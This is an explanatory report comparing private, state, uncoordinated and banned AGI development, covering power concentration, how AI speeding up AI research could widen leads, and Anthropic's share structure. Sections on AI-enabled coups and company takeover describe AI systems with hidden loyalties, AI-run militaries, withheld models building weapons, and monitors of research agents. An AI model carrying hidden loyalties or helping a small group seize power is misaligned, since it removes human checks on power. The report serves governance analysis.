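# Private control, state control, uncoordinated racing and bans on AGI compared: concentration of power, race dynamics and who benefits

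## The four arrangements and how they are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Whoever owned such a system could collect income that now goes to the people who do that work, and could decide who else may use the system and for what. Who develops AGI therefore affects who holds wealth and political power. The four broad arrangements are development by a dominant company, development by a state, uncoordinated development by many rivals, and a ban that stops anyone from developing it. Critics of all four argue that each, left to itself, concentrates power, feeds a race between developers, gives up the technology's benefits, or drives its development elsewhere, and so fails to spread those benefits widely.

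### Terms

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The arrangements can be compared without settling this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) considers AGI capable enough to profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security once fully deployed. If a system passed every test but had none of these effects, the question of who owns it would be much the same as for any other software.

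Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive fields. One route to it is for AI systems to do the research that improves AI. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and the resulting rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, acknowledges that it is unknown how fast an intelligence explosion would go, how long it would last and how far one developer could manage it without outside suppliers.

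Concentration of power means that a small group gains the ability to impose its decisions on others without effective checks. A company with most of a market does not meet this definition as long as courts, customers and competitors can still refuse its demands. The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Forethought sets the threshold at complete world domination.

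Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to trade safety for speed because others may build AGI first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), developers now wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. The qualification is fair, since outsiders can't easily tell which developers really want to slow down.

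*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks, lists concentration of power among the harms and race dynamics among the amplifiers, the conditions that make every harm more likely and more severe. A race is bad because of what it leads to, so an objection to racing has to show that developers in a race cut safety and that this causes harm.

### The pure types

Private control, in its pure form, means that one company owns the leading AGI. Its managers choose which products to develop, whom to sell them to, at what price and with what limits on their use. Shareholders own the company, though a much smaller group may hold the votes. The board has the formal power to stop the company, but the government of its home country has the practical power, because it can forbid a product or a line of development and, as a last resort, seize the company. Forethought rates a private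 company as the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, because the state starts with far more hard power and can watch what the company does.

Under state control, a government owns AGI development or directs it in detail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme case, a single national project that merges all of a country's frontier development under direct government control. In the United States, the executive might try to create one through the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The head of government and a few officials would make the decisions, and the state would own the result in its citizens' name. Legislators, judges and voters could stop the project if they knew enough about it, but governments have kept major projects secret from them before. Bostrom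 recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman did not know of it as vice president. Other states have cruder ways to stop an AGI project, such as threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need.

In uncoordinated development, several companies or states build AGI with no binding agreement on pace or safety. Each project has a separate owner who makes its decisions. A government can halt only the projects on its own soil, so nobody can halt them all. Restraint by a single developer also achieves less than it would under the first two arrangements, because if one company declines to sell something harmful, another may sell it instead.

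A development ban is a legal prohibition, temporary or permanent, on building AI above a stated capability or scale. Governments decide, and nobody owns AGI because none exists. Under a ban, the question of who can stop development becomes who can catch a violator and who has the authority to lift the ban. The pure type binds every country. If only one country bans AGI, development in the rest of the world is still uncoordinated.

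Whether a ban on superintelligence also covers AGI depends on its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill now before the US Congress, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A ban using that definition would also cover AGI. The House bill as introduced refers to AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which might allow AGI that only equals human abilities.

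The United States in late 2026 fits none of the four types, but combines elements of all of them. Private laboratories build its leading models and compete with one another. The federal government is becoming an investor on a scale new in peacetime. It owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The holdings include about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The government is also becoming a supervisor of sorts. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met six companies on 3 December that had signed an accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. In Congress, Senator Bernie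 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bills in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Neither has become law, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before release. But the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and the next day one of the House bill's original backers, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

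### What counts as broad benefit

Broad benefit means that income from AGI, access to its use and a say in its development are all widely shared. An arrangement can deliver one of these without the others. Suppose a single company sells a superb AI assistant to everyone on earth for a dollar a month. Its customers have access, but they have no say in what the company trains next, whom it cuts off or when it raises the price, and the profits go to its shareholders.

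People can also earn income from AI without having a say in how it is developed. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, but small groups hold the controlling stakes. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A holding of that size would bring in money but, on its own, little control. Sanders has separately proposed 50 per cent public ownership of American AI firms and a $1,000 dividend for every American. The dividend would provide income, but whether public ownership gives citizens a say depends on who votes the shares. Conversely, a legislature that can forbid a training run has a say even if its voters own no shares and cannot afford the service.

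The three parts affect one another. People who can use very capable AI can organise, earn and argue better than people who cannot, so people who lose access may also lose influence. But a comparison that gives all three parts a single mark will hide differences between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) does this in its scheme for judging AGI projects, which calls a project "legitimate" if people widely accept it as fair and it distributes the benefits broadly. It is hard to know what mark this scheme should give a project that pays everyone without consulting anyone.

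Whether benefits are "broad" also depends on the population considered. An American national project that shared everything equally among Americans would look generous within the United States, but by Bostrom's figures it would leave out 95.8 per cent of humanity.

### The argument by elimination

The case against the four arrangements has a simple form:

1. Under private control a dominant company gains power that nobody can effectively check, and its owners keep most of the gains.
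2. State control puts that power in the hands of a government and pushes other states to race.
3. Uncoordinated development makes developers trade safety for speed, and one of them may still end up dominant.
4. A ban gives up what AGI would bring, or moves development to people and places beyond its reach.
5. Therefore an arrangement that spreads the benefits must be something other than these four left to themselves.

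The obvious fix for either racing or concentrated power tends to cause the other. Having fewer developers reduces racing but concentrates power, and having more does the reverse.

Belfield reasons in much this way, but finds "only three alternatives" for building advanced AI in the West: big technology companies, a national government, or a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks them on seven properties. The private project comes first only on feasibility and last on legitimacy, security and safety. The national project is the most secure, but comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The allied partnership comes first on five of the seven properties, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate, and they cannot show whether the allied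 project is slightly or vastly safer than the national one.

Earlier comparisons reach different conclusions. Bostrom weighs company, national and international projects and tentatively favours companies whose shares investors worldwide can buy. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compare one Western project with several and guess, with much uncertainty, that merging them would do net harm. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, sets out the pros and cons of a joint project between countries and drafts a treaty for the version he prefers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, compares a global halt, a US national project, light regulation of private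 companies and a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It favours the halt. It rates the options by the risk of losing control of AI, of misuse, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, but not by how benefits are shared, so this report cannot simply adopt its ranking.

The argument works only if the list of arrangements is complete. Belfield's list is complete only if training costs keep climbing into the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is his reason for leaving out start-ups, universities and open-source groups. He accepts that cheaper methods would weaken his case. MIRI's sabotage scenario is a difficult case for the list of four. States that threaten one another have no binding agreement, so their development is by definition uncoordinated, yet the expected result is slower progress. If that stand-off could last, the third premise would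 not hold in every case. Also, if the four arrangements covered every possibility, rejecting them all would leave nothing to choose. The list can therefore be complete only for arrangements without added safeguards, and the "something else" in the conclusion will be one of the four with rules attached, or a mixture of them.

That makes it important that each failure belongs to the arrangement itself and not just to a bad version of it. If a company with a rewritten charter and millions of voting shareholders would spread the benefits, then the first premise counts only against careless private control. One test is whether a safeguard would last once the people it binds had reason to drop it. Hadshar and Davidson, in the Forethought paper, point out that a single project could let many companies resell its models, but officials could reverse that policy, whereas rival firms sell access because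 they need the customers. A defender of state control can fairly ask that the comparison also use the best realistic national project. So can a defender of bans ask for the best realistic ban, since the failure of a law in one country proves little about a treaty among many.

Finally, the alternative has to do better than what it replaces, on the same three parts of benefit and for the same population. The comparison should include how likely the alternative is to come into being, because a project that no government will join spreads no benefit. Bostrom describes the choice as one "between imperfect options", so showing that all four arrangements fall short does not show that a fifth would be better.

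## How a lead in AGI could become power over everyone else

Companies often lead their rivals in a new technology without gaining power over anybody. A chipmaker that is a year ahead earns higher profits until its competitors catch up. The claim that AGI would be different rests on a chain of five steps:

1. AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up.
2. The developer that reaches this point first turns a small lead into a large one.
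3. It keeps its best systems for its own use.
4. Those systems replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
5. The people in charge of the systems use them to gain economic, military or political control.

The leading developer could be a company or a government project, and either could emerge from a crowded race. How a lead in AGI could become power over everyone else therefore matters for private control, state control and uncoordinated development.

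### How a small lead grows

Developers improve AI by training on more chips and by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. By one measure in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Human researchers did most of that work. Once AI systems can do it, an intelligence explosion becomes possible.

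In her newsletter essay *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains how fast progress could widen the gap between AI developers that are now only months apart. When progress is faster, a lead of the same few months is a much larger lead in capability.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rival and both are improving at the same pace. Once the leader's AI does the research, the leader improves ten times as fast. The rival needs three more months to reach that point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. For scale, 30 months before December 2026 was June 2024, eight months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

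The size of the gap then depends on how long the fast progress lasts. If the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, it stays 30 months behind in capability while both keep up that pace. If the leader's pace keeps rising as its models improve, the gap widens further. But if the leader has run out of improvements, the rival catches up three months later. In that case, the leader would have had about half a year to make its advantage permanent.

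The size of the lead is the original gap multiplied by the leader's speed and divided by the rival's. Small changes to the assumptions shrink it a great deal:

| Assumption | Lead when the rival reaches the leader's starting point, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Leader speeds up tenfold, rival not at all | 30 |
| As above, but half of the research process cannot go faster | 5.5 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, rival fivefold from the same day | 6 |
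| Both speed up tenfold from the same day | 3 |

### What could keep the lead small

Limited compute explains the second row. AI research consists largely of experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. An AI workforce that produces ideas ten times as fast still has to test them on the same chips. If half of the process can't go faster, a tenfold gain in the other half less than doubles the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a mild case of this at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code.

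Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to increase capability. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used in training. With *T* fixed, better algorithms help only until *A* equals *T*. Beyond that, capability stays at *T*² until the leader gets more chips.

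The leader could also widen its lead by buying those chips with the income from its products. But a developer that keeps its best systems to itself gives up some of that income, so the third step of the chain works against the second. The lost income might not matter much over a few months, since AI companies are funded mainly by outside investment, not current revenue, but it probably would over years unless a government funded the developer.

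A rival could close the gap faster by theft than by research. If it copies the leader's trained parameters at the end of the third month, it immediately has the leader's current model. It still needs enough chips to run the model at scale, and the leader keeps its staff and unfinished research. Forethought expects the prospect of one project ruling the world to make other countries more willing to steal parameters, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project's facilities. Theft may therefore limit the leader's power, but only in a world already close to war.

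Knowledge also spreads without theft, through staff changing jobs, competitors studying one another's products, and the release of open-weight models. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined Anthropic's pace of research in the autumn of 2026, and the company removed much of the evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly on the grounds that the details might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

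The most important assumption is that the rival gets no help from AI until it has built its own. But developers sell their models, sometimes to one another. If the leader sold its research AI as soon as it was ready, a rival with enough chips could speed up immediately and would stay three months behind. The lead therefore reaches 30 months only if the leader withholds its best system. The leader would have a commercial motive to do so, and also a safety reason, because a system that can design weapons or break into computers is dangerous to sell.

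### Why AI labour matters for political power

A technical lead alone does not make people obey. Rulers have always needed other people to fire guns, collect taxes and run power stations, and those people can refuse. The Soviet hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and identify three risk factors.

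The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems trained to follow the leader's orders, even illegal ones. This requires no lead over other countries, because a president could use an army run on AI against the country's own parliament even if every major power had the same AI. State control would therefore carry this danger even if an intelligence explosion never came.

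Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. A system might appear to serve the ministry or company that uses it while secretly favouring one person or a small group. Officials who would never accept an army openly loyal to a company's chief executive might unknowingly accept one whose loyalty is hidden. If AI systems help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, with fewer human engineers able to notice it. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether independent auditors can detect such loyalties, and they would need deep access to the developer to look for them.

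Exclusive access is the factor that depends on a lead in AGI. A few executives or officials would have planning, persuasion and cyber capabilities that nobody else could match, not even the people whose job is to stop them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing such capabilities among several independent bodies. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.

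History strongly supports part of this argument, since the success of coups has often depended on whether soldiers and officials went along. The technical part is much less certain. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and AI would have to replace many people, including those who build and repair the machines. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, any self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in tasks where software can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Whoever led in those tasks would have formidable cyber weapons well before they had an army.

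AI workforces already need few human supervisors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors screened each action before it took effect, and a second system reviewed finished work and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These checks are meant to catch misbehaving agents and give no protection against an order from the people who run the monitors.

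### Could a company overpower a state?

Cotra thinks the leading company could gain power over everyone else if progress is fast enough. She argues that AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so defenders need AI to find and repair them first. She expects defence against fraud, propaganda and drone attacks to require AI too, until police forces and armies depend on AI for protection against AI. A government can check one company's system with another's while several companies sell systems of similar quality, but if one company is far ahead, no other system is good enough to check its product.

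She describes two routes from there to power. The company could supply the government with AI loyal to its chief executive, which would be like staffing the state with foreign double agents. Or it could sell nothing, keep its best AI in-house and have it develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls the second route plausible, depending on how quickly AI improves once it does AI research itself.

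Cotra doubts that keeping several companies level with one another is the answer, because it would be hard to do and a tighter race would leave less time for safety work. She favours two rules, both verified by a third party. One would require companies to sell any model that they use internally. In the three-month example, this would cut the lead from 30 months back to about three, provided that the rival could afford the chips. The drawback is that criminals and hostile states could try to buy the same model. The other rule would require companies to train AI to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing the training.

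In the Forethought note on AGI and world government, William MacAskill argues that someone has to decide what a project's AGI should do when its written principles are unclear, and who may change those principles. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control both the AGI and the more capable systems it goes on to build. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in fact, whatever its legal status, though it could still choose to hand power back.

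MacAskill presents these abilities as speculation and accepts that bottlenecks could limit them, competitors could catch up and existing governments could cope. He tentatively concludes that if the scenario is a serious possibility, it counts in favour of a project led by governments, and by several democracies instead of one. A company's board was not designed to govern a country, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it.

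MacAskill's case for a coalition of democracies over a single ruler is partly numerical. He argues that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. This is a reasonable measure of how many moral views have a voice, but it poorly captures what the unrepresented billions stand to lose. MacAskill himself wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

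Cotra and MacAskill disagree about whether a government would act in time. MacAskill expects the state to take over a company that was becoming too powerful, perhaps in haste and without allies. In Cotra's scenario, the company gets far enough ahead that the state depends on it before a takeover can happen. In the three-month example, officials would have to recognise the speed-up, agree on a response and carry it out in about the time METR took to study Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks there with access to confidential data and staff, and could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. A tenfold speed-up would be easier to spot, but officials would start with less access. A successful takeover would also leave power as concentrated as before, with the government holding it.

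### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code. When it compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, its 2025 models won half of the comparisons and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64 per cent.

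In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work had reached AL5.

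The index calls for some caution because Anthropic's own model judged how much of the company's work it does. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Even an accurate index would not measure how fast AI improves, because the tasks AI leads might never have held up progress.

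The three-month example depends on speed, which METR's study, published on 5 November, measured more directly. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, short of a sustained doubling, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released and estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for other sources of error. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

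This is better evidence than anything before it. METR gave little weight to polls in which Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an Anthropic risk report, had already questioned such surveys and warned that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But the index behind the new figure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

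A doubling is still a long way from a process that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. It is set at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The capability measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, *c*, is about 6.5. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, *u*, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

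The estimate of the actual value uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent a point, which makes the whole product roughly 0.56. If these numbers are right, AI is speeding up research, but the speed-up would fade without more people and chips. METR's result is compatible with this, since Anthropic's pace doubled while its supply of chips was still growing.

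This conclusion could change in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. They also think the return on each point is rising. If so, an average over the whole period understates the present value. The value of *r* may also be wrong. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

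The best reason to expect the loop to stall is that AI may take the easy improvements and leave the hard ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but may clear only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times faster. It gave six AI models the improved code and up to $10,000 each. Their contributions were small, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, whereas METR roughly estimated that people could gain 1 per cent in speed for about $2,500. METR's November study likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly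 twice as fast with help from AI* reports. But METR also saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

If a rival's own research did not speed up at all, a three-month lead would grow to 5.7 months at the pace METR measured, or to between four and nine months across METR's full range. But rivals may be speeding up too. OpenAI, for one, said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

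## Private control: how one company could come to dominate, and what restrains it

A company could also pull away from its rivals by ordinary commercial means, without an intelligence explosion. It would spend more on training than its rivals could afford, sell the best model, and use the income to buy chips for a better one. If it also controlled the supply of computing, or kept its strongest model for its own use, its rivals would have even less chance of catching up. All of these advantages exist in today's AI market, but they have not so far produced one dominant company.

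### From high costs to monopoly

Training a model is a fixed cost that doesn't rise with the number of users. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts it at about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Few organisations can pay that much. Customers' preferences also help the big developers. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that people prefer one assistant that does everything, so a specialised model finds few users even where it is better.

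High costs alone limit a market to a few companies, not to one. Suppose customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. If staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year, six companies can do it without making a loss. At $40 billion, only one can. A monopoly emerges this way only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than what customers will pay.

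Recent growth rates suggest the opposite. Grogan cites an estimate that the cost of frontier training has risen 2.4-fold a year, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled in about seven months, from $3 billion in May 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year. If other developers' sales grow at a similar pace, the number of developers the market can support is rising. The comparison is rough, because developers also pay for staff and experiments, and Anthropic's sales are only part of the market.

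Revenue could still entrench a leader if more sales paid for a better model and the better model won more sales. Investors interrupt this loop when they pay for a laggard's chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing and $26 billion in a private placement, according to Dagens PS's *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering*. Together, these are almost seven times the company's sales in the first half of the year, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives as $16 billion. A leader would pull away on revenue only if investors stopped funding everyone else, which they might do suddenly if they came to believe that one company had already won.

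Chips and cloud services are a more likely bottleneck. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, more than 20 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. A customer can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, but Grogan argues that leaving a cloud company is harder, because moving large amounts of data is slow and expensive and government security approvals take years to obtain.

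A cloud company could use this hold to dominate AI if it refused to serve rival developers or charged them ruinous prices, and they had no other supplier. At present, a developer that Google turned away or overcharged could go to Amazon or Microsoft. Google comes closest to owning the whole chain, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and develops the Gemini models, but this did not keep it in the lead. On 4 September 2026 it ranked seventh among developers on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

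Keeping the best model in-house is the hardest of these advantages for outsiders to see, because rankings of released models would miss the lead it gives. OpenAI sells its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Globaia notes that when METR studied Anthropic, the company had newer models in-house than it had released. A company that withheld a model entirely would have to make up for the lost sales by using the model to speed up research or to run businesses that compete with former customers.

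### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from the end of February 2024 to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. This count includes models that overtook another model from the same company, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* makes the market sound more open than it was when it reports that the lead changed hands 17 times.

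When Epoch AI's record-holding models are grouped by company, OpenAI led from September 2024 to early June 2026 for all but about six weeks, when Google led with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI was not ahead by much. When GPT-5.2 Pro retook the lead in December 2025, it scored 154.7 points against Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4, a gap well inside the index's margin of error. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, and it acknowledges that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

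Since then the lead has been harder to assign. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which gave Anthropic its first lead since 2024, but Epoch's table for its count of leading models puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Programming is a large part of AI research, so the overall leader may not be the company best placed to speed up its own research.

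By November Google had gone from seventh to first on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then overtook it with 65 points. Its closest competitors, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), were GPT-6.2 Astra, at about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60. OpenAI priced the new Astra 20 per cent below its predecessor, and its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the old Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A company with no serious rivals would have had little reason to offer customers these savings.

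These figures are good evidence that no company has a monopoly on the best released models, but weaker evidence about a market for AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Every change of leader so far has therefore been among products that could not yet replace the staff of a small research organisation.

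### The argument that no single model can win

Grogan thinks the expectation of one winner is based on a mistake. He calls the supposed winner a "singleton", a large, closed, proprietary model that handles every task by itself. He says AI companies and their investors believed that whoever could afford the largest training run would own this model and could charge almost any price for it.

Grogan argues that an expensive training run gives a company no lasting protection from competitors. Larger runs, he says, have brought smaller gains. GPT-4 cost well over ten times as much as GPT-3 but raised the score on a well-known test of general knowledge only from about 70 to 86.4 per cent. Meanwhile, other methods have improved AI at lower cost. Developers refine a model after its main training, give it more time to reason before it answers, or combine several models with search and other tools.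 GPT-5, for instance, outperformed GPT-4.5 with less computation in its main training run. Competitors can copy these methods because researchers publish them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending less than $6 million to train a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Grogan concludes that models will become interchangeable and that profits will then go to companies with private data, established customers or cloud infrastructure.

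The claim about shrinking gains is weak. A test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in points have to shrink as models approach the maximum. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from 30 per cent to 13.6 per cent. The DeepSeek figure is also less dramatic than it looks, because it leaves out the experiments that made the training run possible, which can take far more computation than the run itself. The cheaper methods still need chips, and if longer reasoning produces better answers, the company with the most computing power can run the longest reasoning.

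Later evidence has gone against Grogan's claim that open-weight models have caught up. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The revision moved 60 per cent of the index to tests with private questions or answers, so some of the earlier parity may have come from open-weight models doing better on public tests. Grogan also expected stock market investors to value AI companies more soberly than private investors had. Instead, Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, roughly four times its private valuation in February. That first price could be wrong, and a later fall would support his prediction.

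The more durable part of his argument is that a better model alone may not protect its owner for long. But power could still concentrate elsewhere. If models become cheap and interchangeable while customers remain tied to a few clouds, the power to set terms moves from the developers to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Quirke and colleagues propose another way to avoid a single winner, using "routers" that send each question to the most suitable of many models. Most of the group work for Martian, which builds such routers. Their proposal would help specialised developers reach customers, though whoever ran the dominant router would decide which developers got the business.

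### Who holds the votes

Competition limits what a company can do to outsiders, but the limits within the company depend on who can replace its managers. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, has an unusually elaborate arrangement for deciding this. Its filing creates five classes of stock and offers only one to the public, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

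| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' personal holdings | One vote per share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters |
| F | A company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
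| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general votes unless the law requires them |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can usually direct the Class F share, because each has one vote on how to use it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot direct it alone. New investors can't dilute the share, because its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent however many Class A shares the company issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The share lapses only in special circumstances. For example, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes it back after a further 450 days.

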